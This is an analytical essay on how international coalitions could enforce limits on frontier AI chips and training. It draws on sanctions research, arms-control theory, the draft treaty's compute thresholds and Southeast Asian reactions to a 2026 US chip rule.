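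Acting in a broader coalition can lower or raise each member's costs. Members lost less by sanctioning Russia together than they would have alone, but more by sanctioning Iran together, because the joint embargo on Iran covered oil and gas that many of them could not easily replace. The burden is also uneven. Bartsch reports that Malta, Estonia and Latvia lost heavily from the Russia sanctions while adding little to Russia's losses. The transfers in the last row would compensate such countries, and the United States would be the largest contributor to both funds, paying about $4.4 billion in total.

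Chowdhry and colleagues cite a study of 96 episodes of US sanctions, which found that third countries tended to cooperate when it cost them little and to undercut the sanctions when it cost them a lot. Much of the cost of the chip controls falls on a few equipment makers and their governments, and no fund compensates them, which could make the coalition harder to hold together.

All of these figures measure economic harm, which matters for punishment, but a country that loses 2 per cent of its income may still be able to buy every chip its leading laboratory needs.

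### Members that change their minds

For decades, the data suggested that sanctions imposed by coalitions did not work more often, even if they did more damage. Drezner lists four studies in which the successful sanctions had the least international cooperation, and he knew of no statistical test that had found a clear benefit from cooperation.

He looked for an explanation in 110 sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. More than half involved no cooperation, and only ten involved a great deal.

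One possibility was that governments assemble coalitions only for their hardest disputes, which they would probably lose anyway. If so, cooperation should have been more common in territorial disputes and in disputes between hostile states, but it wasn't. Another was that a coalition needs a lofty principle to unite it and then cannot compromise. In late 1990, for example, Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands, and the coalition had to refuse because its members had united around Kuwait's sovereignty. But across the cases, sanctions that appealed to sovereignty lasted no longer than others.

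The evidence fitted a third explanation, that members join and later drop out. Coalitions without an international organisation's support won smaller concessions than countries acting alone, but cooperation helped when it had that support. Drezner concluded that a target facing an informal coalition has good reason to wait for it to break up.

His estimates imply that the risk is larger than the reward. With an international organisation's support, a coalition at the highest level of cooperation on his scale scores about half a point higher than a single country on the index that predicts the size of the concession. Without that support, it scores about 1.8 points lower than the single country. (One point is one standard deviation of the variation the model doesn't explain.) These comparisons assume that the coalition and the single country do the same economic damage. Broad coalitions in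 fact do more, which raises both figures by about half a point. Only 24 cases had organisational support, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

The US grain embargo shows how a coalition can break down. In January 1980 Jimmy Carter cut grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, and the other main exporters promised not to replace the lost grain. The Soviets offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina withdrew within days and signed a five-year deal with them in April, after which Australia and Canada increased their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

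The sceptics are therefore right that when some countries comply, others profit more. In Drezner's data, the damage to sanctions came mainly from governments that reversed their policy, and smuggling seems to have mattered less. The average target lost 1.04 per cent of national product when one country acted without organisational support, 3.27 per cent when a broad coalition acted without it, and 3.73 per cent when a coalition had it. If smugglers had been undoing the sanctions of unsupported coalitions, those coalitions should have caused much smaller losses than supported ones. This finding is less reassuring for chip controls, because smuggling too small to affect national income could still supply a large training run.

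Drezner thinks international organisations hold a coalition together by reassuring members in advance that others will stand firm, not by punishing those who defect. These organisations can also direct money to wavering countries, as they did for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and they give governments an excuse to resist lobbying at home. In 1993 and 1994, Japan hesitated to sanction North Korea without a United Nations mandate, partly because Japanese political parties had awkward financial links with an association of Korean residents. A mandate would have made joining the sanctions easier to defend.

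Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, contrary to the older finding. They used a newer database that includes threats governments never had to carry out, so the older result may partly reflect which cases the compilers had recorded.

They also found that the advantage depended on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an international institution took part. The reasoning comes from bargaining models in which each country has a preferred outcome on every issue. If the coalition makes only one demand, its members differ only over how much to demand. If it makes several, the target can offer each member something on the issue that member cares about most, and the members may no longer agree on what to refuse. An institution limits these disagreements by fixing the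 demands in advance.

The two studies disagree about coalitions in general but agree about institutions. Later work by Bapat and colleagues also found that institutional involvement was reliably associated with success. The US-led effort against China is at a disadvantage because no organisation backs it and the dispute covers much more than chips.

### When targets hit back

A target can refuse to comply without retaliating, so we need separate evidence on retaliation. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studied 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005. When several states acted together, he counted each state and the target as a separate pair, which gave 2,007 pairs. He recorded a countersanction if the target imposed its own sanctions on the other state in the pair within 365 days.

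The selection effect appears here too, since a weak country that expects retaliation may never carry out its threat. Mertens therefore jointly estimated which threats led to sanctions and which of those sanctions met with countersanctions. He accounted for trade between the two states, long-standing rivalry, the importance of the issue and whether the target was a democracy. Countersanctions were rare in his main analysis, occurring in 73 of a little over 1,000 cases where sanctions were imposed.

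The chance of retaliation depended on the size of the coalition's combined economy compared with the target's, and on whether an international organisation supported the sanctions.

| | Coalition over 100 times the target's size | Coalition under a third of the target's size |
|---|---|---|
| Without an organisation's support | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| With an organisation's support | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Averaged over all cases, support reduced the risk of retaliation by 3.8 percentage points, and almost all of the benefit went to weaker coalitions. A very strong coalition already deters retaliation because it can do more harm, so support adds little. Mertens argues that support helps a weak coalition, which lacks this deterrent, because the target has reason to think other members of the organisation might join in if it escalates, and because retaliation looks less justified.

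One of Mertens's examples is the 1973 oil embargo, which Arab producers coordinated through their own organisation, OAPEC. The United States was far richer, but it responded with diplomacy and domestic energy measures. In another example, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose over $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States in 2015 over meat labelling, and the United States did not retaliate. Retaliation would have broken WTO rules as well as looked bad, so this case shows the value of a legal process at least as much as the value of legitimacy. Mertens accepts that nobody knows what these targets would have done otherwise.

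The broader finding, that an organisation's support is associated with less retaliation, is fairly robust. It holds under different measures of economic and military strength, and after accounting for sanctions that several countries imposed together outside any organisation, so support is not merely a sign that a coalition is large. When Mertens tested 14 organisations separately, 11 of them, including the OECD, the IMF and the WTO, were associated with less retaliation. Organisations may choose disputes in which the target was unlikely to retaliate anyway, but the effect remained when he modelled the decision to give support alongside the decision to retaliate. In another check, he followed each pair of countries over 11 years. The extra benefit for weaker coalitions was still clear, but the general benefit of support was no longer statistically significant once he included the full set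 of factors.

His figures allow a rough calculation for a case nearer to China's. Without an international organisation's support, a coalition 1.5 times the size of its target, roughly the position of the United States acting alone against China, would face about an 8 per cent chance of countersanctions. Doubling the coalition's size would reduce that to about 6 per cent. With an organisation's support, the chance would be under 2 per cent for either coalition. These estimates are surely too low for the United States and China, which have restricted each other's trade for years, and the data end in 2005. China and Russia have since prepared for such disputes. Liu and Mertens point out in *The Target Strikes Back* that both adopted laws on using sanctions in 2021. Still, the comparison suggests that recruiting more allies would lower the risk far less than obtaining an international organisation's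 support.

Some evidence also supports the worry about weak members. A target can retaliate against only some members of a coalition, and when Mertens measured each state's economy separately, smaller states again faced more retaliation. The decision model in the last section treated the enforcers as a single actor with one probability of giving way, but in a real coalition the target can look for the member most likely to give way.

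His study counted only economic responses, so it offers little evidence about encirclement. Japan's case is a warning, because in the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of its oil, and it attacked in December. Its leaders already spoke of encirclement, and they saw their reserves shrinking month by month. A chip embargo puts less immediate pressure on a country, because the chips it already has keep working. But a government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first might feel a similar need to act before it was too late.

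### Three coalitions in practice

The longest test of joint technology controls was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted Western exports to the communist countries from 1949 to 1994. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Members met constantly in Paris and agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each could veto an exception another wanted.

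CoCom had to soften its terms because Western European countries wanted more trade with the East than the United States did. The committee cut its lists of restricted goods heavily in 1954 and again in 1958. In 1957 Britain abandoned the tougher rules for China, and other countries followed. Companies also broke the rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, that could make quieter submarine propellers. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

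Yet the committee lasted for more than four decades. Its routine meetings and shared lists gave members much of the reassurance that Drezner expects from a formal organisation, and nearly all the members relied on American protection. The Soviet Union responded mainly by smuggling, spying and copying Western computers. Its electronics stayed well behind the West's, though central planning was probably a large part of the reason. It seldom retaliated economically, since it sold the West little besides fuel and raw materials and needed the income. China's position is very different, because its factories supply most of the countries that might restrict it.

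United Nations sanctions on North Korea come much closer to the ideal coalition, because the target was small, the coalition included nearly every country, and an international organisation backed it. The Security Council imposed the first sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. By the end of 2017, unanimous resolutions had banned its main exports, including coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and capped its fuel imports. Every UN member had a duty to enforce them, including China, which handles around nine-tenths of North Korea's trade.

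North Korea had little to withhold from other countries, so it could hardly retaliate economically, but it didn't comply either. It tested its most powerful nuclear device in September 2017, and it has obtained fuel through transfers between ships at sea and money by stealing cryptocurrency. The breadth of the coalition left it with few good responses, but evasion still funded a programme that its government valued above almost anything else.

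The coalition behind the UN sanctions on North Korea then weakened from within. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. Russia later obtained North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored breaches. Russia could end the panel's investigations with its veto, but it could not repeal the sanctions, because that would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. UN support kept the sanctions formally in force but did not keep a powerful member committed to them.

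Export controls on chipmaking equipment are a much smaller test case. During Donald Trump's first term, American officials pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and the Dutch did not renew the export licence. The United States issued its wider controls alone in October 2022, so Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China much of what their American competitors could not. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands then introduced rules that did not name China. Japan's rules, covering 23 types of equipment, took effect that July, and the Dutch rules followed in September.

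The United States could pressure Japan and the Netherlands as well as persuade them, since both depend on it for their defence. It also had a basis for claiming authority over ASML's machines, because they contain American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. When it extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both governments could therefore either write their own rules or be subject to American ones.

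Chinese chipmakers took advantage of the delay and the narrower allied terms to buy heavily. China accounted for close to half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, much of it older equipment that the rules still allowed. Beijing has also put pressure on the smaller partners, as in its dispute with the Netherlands over the chipmaker Nexperia, but neither has abandoned its controls. The coalition has held even though Drezner's findings imply that it should be fragile without an international organisation behind it. It has probably held because, as with CoCom, one member has great power over the others, and so few countries make the equipment that each can easily see what the rest are doing.

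In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a larger grouping that promotes cooperation on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The first countries to sign its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia. The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign then. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The non-binding declaration does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale, so we can infer little from the group's growth about how many countries would restrict China if Washington asked them to.

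### A coalition with China inside it

A coalition's membership may matter more than its size. A US-led group faces a target with a vast economy, its own chipmakers and a Security Council veto. The group's smaller members make sacrifices to preserve what many governments see as an American lead.

If China joined the United States in restricting everyone else, countries that refused to cooperate would lose their largest potential alternative supplier and could no longer turn to Huawei for chips. The Security Council could then support the restrictions, though Russia, Britain and France would each still have a veto. The combined US and Chinese economies would also be many times larger than any remaining country's, which on Mertens's figures makes retaliation less likely.

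The United States and China could not cut off the chip supply on their own, because the main chokepoints are in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing a treaty as a state, but restrictions could apply there without that. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American export law already covers its chip factories.

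Advocates of a US–China agreement sometimes expect nearly all other states to follow. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and which every member of the UN has ratified. *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict* (Mertens 2022) attributes the protocol's success to a powerful coalition that had UN support and combined trade restrictions with rewards for cooperating. It contrasts this with the European Union's attempt in 2012 to charge for carbon emissions from international flights. Twenty-six countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate, and the EU gave way. Both policies had an environmental purpose, but the most powerful states opposed the second.

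The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Industry soon had affordable replacements for the banned chemicals, and no country expected to dominate the others by continuing to make them, so governments gave up very little by joining. Most governments have no frontier AI project and would also give up little by renouncing superintelligence, so many could plausibly sign. But their signatures would be weak evidence that they would enforce the agreement, which would require signatories with large data centres to inspect their own companies and turn away paying customers.

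The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together despite their rivalry, and about 190 states have joined. It recognises five nuclear powers, but four other states now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. India has long objected that the treaty lets some countries keep weapons it forbids to others. A US–China agreement that let its founders keep the most capable existing AI systems would draw the same objection, most likely from countries with the talent and money to build their own. A halt that bound both founders as strictly as everyone else would be easier to defend, but four holdouts would still seriously threaten it.

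The founders might also stop trusting each other. China has tended to loosen its enforcement of sanctions on North Korea when its relations with Washington have deteriorated. In a joint AI coalition, either power could ignore a third country's data centres to gain leverage in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The other would then have to decide whether to keep restraining its own laboratories while the third country continued a project it could no longer stop.

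## How civilian goods and dispersed suppliers change enforcement

Before a coalition can act against a data centre in a third country, it has to find out what the data centre is doing. The same chips might train a forbidden model one week and run a bank's customer service the next. If the coalition guesses wrong, it harms a lawful business, and restricting everyone as a precaution harms many more.

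No AI agreement has had to solve this problem yet, so the evidence comes from the history of arms control, the numbers in the draft treaty, and the reaction in Southeast Asia to the November 2026 US rule.

### Telling uses apart, and the cost of looking

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so calling something dual-use tells us little about whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) split the idea into two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether makers develop it the same way for both purposes, where users deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how many uses the technology has across the armed forces and the economy. It tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper.

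When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. That access harms the inspected state more when the technology is highly integrated into its military and civilian economy, because inspectors also learn about weapons and products that the agreement does not cover.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two problems combine. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each state. Inspectors need 2 units of access if military and civilian uses look different, and 6 if they look alike. For each unit of access, the inspected state loses secrets worth 1 if the technology has few other uses, and 3 if it has many. The table shows the total loss in each case, with examples as Vaynman and Volpe classify them.

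| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses look different** | 2 (long-range missiles since about 1970) | 6 (warships, aircraft) |
| **Uses look alike** | 6 (nuclear material) | 18 (satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons) |

States can tolerate either problem alone. Only in the last combination, where both are present and each makes the other worse, do the drawbacks of an agreement outweigh its benefits. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

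Long-range rockets are Vaynman and Volpe's best test, because their military and civilian uses became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars credit better spy satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe reply by citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate, in which analysts stressed how different the rockets themselves had become.

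Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. By the late 1970s, both armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Reagan administration later decided that the inspections needed to settle such questions would reveal too much.

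It is hard to tell from outside what happens inside a nuclear plant, but nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond the nuclear industry. West Germany eventually accepted inspection.

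Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies into 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and these produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. This pattern rests on few cases, and the two scholars scored each one themselves. They also left out components such as the microprocessor, so applying the theory to AI chips goes beyond their data.

They nevertheless expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. Scher and colleagues could not accept that for superintelligence, because they expect no second chance. In the table's terms, they value an agreement at far more than 18. Someone who shares that view can accept Vaynman and Volpe's theory and still think a halt is possible.

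### Where the inputs fall

| Input | Can inspectors tell restricted from permitted use? | How widely does the economy use it? | Who can supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Poorly from outside a plant, well from a sample | Narrowly, mainly for power and research | A few states and companies |
| Chemical precursors | Poorly, since many go into both products and weapons | Very widely | Many chemical companies |
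| AI chips | Disputed | Widely | Few makers, many owners |
| Model weights | Poorly | Widely | Few developers until a release or leak, then anyone |
| Algorithms | Very poorly | Widely | Anyone who understands them |

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while bombs use around 90 per cent. An inspector can measure that percentage in a sample, but no measurement of an AI model's weights gives comparable evidence of how somebody intends to use them.

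States can regulate even very common inputs, as they do with chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals partly by how much lawful use they have. A country may hold no more than a tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which has almost no lawful use. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, but plastics makers now need it, so factories may produce it in bulk if they declare it and accept inspection. Chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Vaynman and Volpe still class chemical weapons as niche, because armies gave them only a narrow role and inspections exposed little about wider military strength. Armed forces are adopting AI for many jobs, so inspections of AI would reveal more.

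Whether inspectors can tell permitted from prohibited uses of AI chips depends on what the rule prohibits. Vaynman and Volpe considered a distinction between military and civilian AI, and they expect any sign of it to be deep in the code. The draft treaty instead distinguishes training large new models from running existing ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data, so inspectors could monitor the connections between them or require slow cables that make large training runs impractical. US chip controls depend on whether a Chinese company is behind the customer, which no one can tell by examining the chip.

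Inspectors can count chips, although what an AI system can do "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write of AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Scher and colleagues say current AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised arithmetic units, though they concede that no clear boundary separates these chips from others.

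The draft's distinction between training and use is also less clear than it looks. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successes, so much of the computing in a training run resembles ordinary use.

### Many uses and many sources

An input is diffuse when many people can supply it, whether or not it is dual-use. Extreme-ultraviolet machines make chips for phones as well as for AI, but only ASML sells them. Landmines have almost no civilian use, yet dozens of countries have made them.

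AI chips are dual-use but pass through supply chokepoints, so enforcers can restrict new supply without inspecting anyone. These restrictions also deny chips to lawful buyers. Algorithms are both dual-use and diffuse. Model weights become diffuse once someone publishes or steals them, and nobody can recall the copies.

| | Uses look alike | Many lawful users | Many sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evasion** | Violators can work inside a permitted facility | Illegal purchases are easier to hide among legal ones | The target can switch supplier |
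| **False accusation** | Lawful users resemble violators | There are more lawful users to accuse | It is harder to trace who supplied whom |
| **Harm to bystanders** | Enforcers restrict whole groups because they cannot pick out the violators | Each restriction disrupts more of the economy | Controls have to reach more countries and companies |
| **Willingness to enforce** | Governments hesitate to act on weak evidence | Companies at home lobby against the rule | Each supplier doubts that its own restraint matters |

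False accusations, like inspection costs, increase in the dead zone. Suppose ten of 1,000 data centres break the rule, and a check catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful ones. Enforcers would accuse nine violators and about 50 innocent operators, so about 15 per cent of accusations would be correct. If the check wrongly flagged only one lawful operator in a thousand, about 90 per cent would be correct. With the original check, about 95 per cent would be correct if the industry had only 20 facilities and ten of them broke the rule.

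Singapore has already had to explain misleading data of this kind. Sales records made it look like one of the world's largest importers of AI chips, because companies with operations there accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's sales. In February 2025 the government said that only 1 per cent of those sales physically arrived in the country, Latiff and Kok report in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. Billing through one country and shipping to another is normal in the chip trade, but a smuggler would do the same.

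Malaysia has had similar trouble establishing the facts. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said customs checks had not yet found where the alleged re-exports took place, and he asked Washington for a list of the companies importing the chips, as Lowyat.NET's *Anwar* reported. The two governments also disagree about whether three companies that Washington blacklisted are all Malaysian. Kuala Lumpur says only two are.

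### What sixteen chips can do

The draft treaty sets size limits meant to leave ordinary users alone. It measures size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (US export rules measure chip speed as total processing performance, which for an H100 is 989 times 16, or 15,824.) Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit, but a university with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would.

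The draft also limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Runs below 10²² FLOP would face no oversight. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in writing before they began. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for uses that the treaty's technical body judged safe. Further training of existing models would also be illegal above 10²³.

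A run's duration is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

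| Training run on 16 H100s | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, the limit for retraining existing models | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models | 5 years | 2 years |
| A model as capable as today's 10²⁴ run, after two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |

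Under either set of assumptions, a violator with sixteen unmonitored chips could pass 10²² within weeks but would need years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues accept the first gap because models trained at around 10²² have so far seemed harmless. The second row is more worrying because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models, and someone could retrain one past the legal limit in a few months without owning enough chips to attract an inspection.

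A group could also combine small clusters. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would cost about $50 million and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if the chips worked together perfectly. The draft would count them as one cluster once they shared a job. Detecting such a network would be harder than finding a large building with its own power supply, although today's methods would run much more slowly over ordinary internet connections.

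The last row shows the main weakness. Each year, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, in two years the five-year run would take only about 0.6 years (5 ÷ 9). Even if the computing needed only halved each year, the run would take 15 months. At the threefold rate, enforcers would have to cut the 16-chip limit to less than one chip after three years to keep the original margin. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² and escape monitoring.

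The limits have probably already lost some of their margin. Scher and colleagues published the draft in late 2025 and chose 10²⁴ because it was somewhat below the computing used to train strong models of the time, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴). After one more year of progress at the historical rate, a training run at the legal limit could match DeepSeek-V3.

The treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately, but keeping them lower beyond 30 days would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Each reduction would also subject more lawful owners to inspection, and eventually the limits would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

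### Why the draft restricts research, and the objections

The draft tries to stop gains in efficiency so that the limits do not have to keep shrinking. It would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. The 16-chip limit is based on computing speed, so more efficient chips would not raise it, but they would make an illegal cluster smaller and easier to hide. Members could not fund, teach or publish research on the prohibited list. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

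Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think this could work because few people matter. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If he is right, expertise is less widely spread than algorithms. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a watch list of today's experts would miss whoever has the next important idea.

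General research is very hard to separate from applied research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper on machine translation, which looks like a permitted application, so an inspector applying the draft that year could easily have approved the project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, or roughly two years of normal progress.

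They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing. They answer that most researchers want a legal career, so a ban on funding and publication would slow the field even where inspectors detected nothing. That seems plausible for universities and companies, but less so for a government that wants the research done in secret.

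The precedents for restricting technical information are mixed. Since 1946, US law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the courts have never settled whether that violates free speech. Scher and colleagues also cite US export controls on cryptography, which did not stop encryption from spreading. Philip Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and people abroad soon had copies. Nuclear secrets were easier to protect because using them takes a rare material, whereas a better AI training method needs only chips that many people already own.

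Critics also fear that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and approve computing. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. That comparison persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a halt. The research ban may also hinder the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for, because methods for making models safer often make them more useful too.

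The ban may be less necessary than the calculation suggests. Researchers test new training methods on large numbers of chips, so limiting chips should also slow their research. Some improvements may help only very large training runs. Nobody knows how much of the threefold annual gain would continue under a strict limit on computing.

AI systems that can do AI research make enforcement harder. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues focused on restricting training because they thought running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues were calling the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering crucial. If a permitted model can be used to do forbidden research, inspectors can no longer assume that ordinary use is harmless. They would have to check what the model was working on, which would mean reading lawful customers' private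 work.

### Who paid in Southeast Asia

Share prices give an early measure of what the US rule of November 2026 costs bystanders. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. Latiff and Kok reported that shares in two Malaysian suppliers of data-centre infrastructure, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell nearly 20 per cent the day after the rule's release, and that YTL Power, a partner of Nvidia, lost almost 10 per cent.

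Investors were calmer about Singapore. The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule* reports that three funds that own data centres lost between 0.5 and 2.2 per cent, while the telecoms company Singtel, which expected little effect, closed 2.5 per cent higher. These are one-day movements, and investors were already nervous after Nvidia's chief executive resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion.

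Malaysia has the most to lose. It has approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, compared with about $22.6 billion in Thailand. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, modelled a worst case in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is delayed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reported that this would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, a small loss for an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A lasting loss of investment would do more damage than CIMB modelled.

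Within each country, the burden depends on who the data centres' customers are. US companies account for only about 30 per cent of the 8.4 gigawatts that Malaysia's data centres had contracted by June, and analysts find the other users harder to identify, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. Thai data centres with Chinese tenants expect weaker demand. In Singapore, Keppel said that American cloud companies had taken most of its space and that it expected no significant effect. Ming San Soong, an analyst at MBSB Research, expected the longest delays at sites that rely on Chinese AI customers or rent out chips through opaque arrangements, according to Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*.

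The exemption for American buyers therefore shifts business towards the enforcer's own companies. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers still needs a licence, while a nearby American competitor only has to meet reporting requirements. Washington has a reason to treat them differently, since it can punish an American company more easily, but the Malaysian operator loses business to a foreign rival because of a rule aimed at China.

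Few analysts predicted a collapse. Foo Zhiwei of Macquarie Capital expected a "slowdown, not a halt", and operators in Singapore still had more would-be tenants than space. CGS International, a brokerage, thought the city might gain if it became known as a trusted place for lawful computing. Investment could also move to countries with fewer licensing requirements, so some of the investment that one bystander country loses may go to another.

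### Whether bystanders become opponents

Malaysia's first response was to comply. Within two days of the rule, the government told data centres to follow it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It also promised to tell operators not to serve companies the United States had blacklisted. Johari said the reason for cooperating was to protect Malaysia's exports to the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit in 2025. That is more than three times the average annual value of the data-centre investment approved since 2021. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest why Malaysia would not risk its exports for data-centre investment. This fits Miller's finding that dependent states tend to give way.

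Malaysia's cooperation has limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce the conditions on American chips but would not restrict Chinese companies or block their data centres, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026). He called Beijing easier to deal with than Washington. Malaysia and six other Southeast Asian countries have joined a China-led organisation for AI cooperation, but Anwar is also open to joining Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. He has said foreign investors who want Malaysia's help in protecting their supply chains will have to pay for it, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026).

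Singapore has gone further. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it could assist US checks on companies and their use of imported chips. Opinion in Thailand was divided when an earlier draft of such a rule emerged in 2025. The head of the Federation of Thai Industries saw no problem as long as buyers used the chips in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US blocks AI chip access to China, warning sign for Thailand, Malaysia* (2025). Pathom Indarodom, who runs the technology company SVOA, told the Bangkok Post (*Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*) that Thailand might have to turn to Chinese technology if it lost access to Western chips.

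So far, the costs have made partner governments reluctant, but none openly opposes the restrictions. Only a few weeks have passed, and governments may harden their position if Washington refuses many licences. Reluctance alone can weaken enforcement, which depends on officials actively looking for violations. A government can meet every American condition while making little effort to find out who owns a data centre's largest customer.

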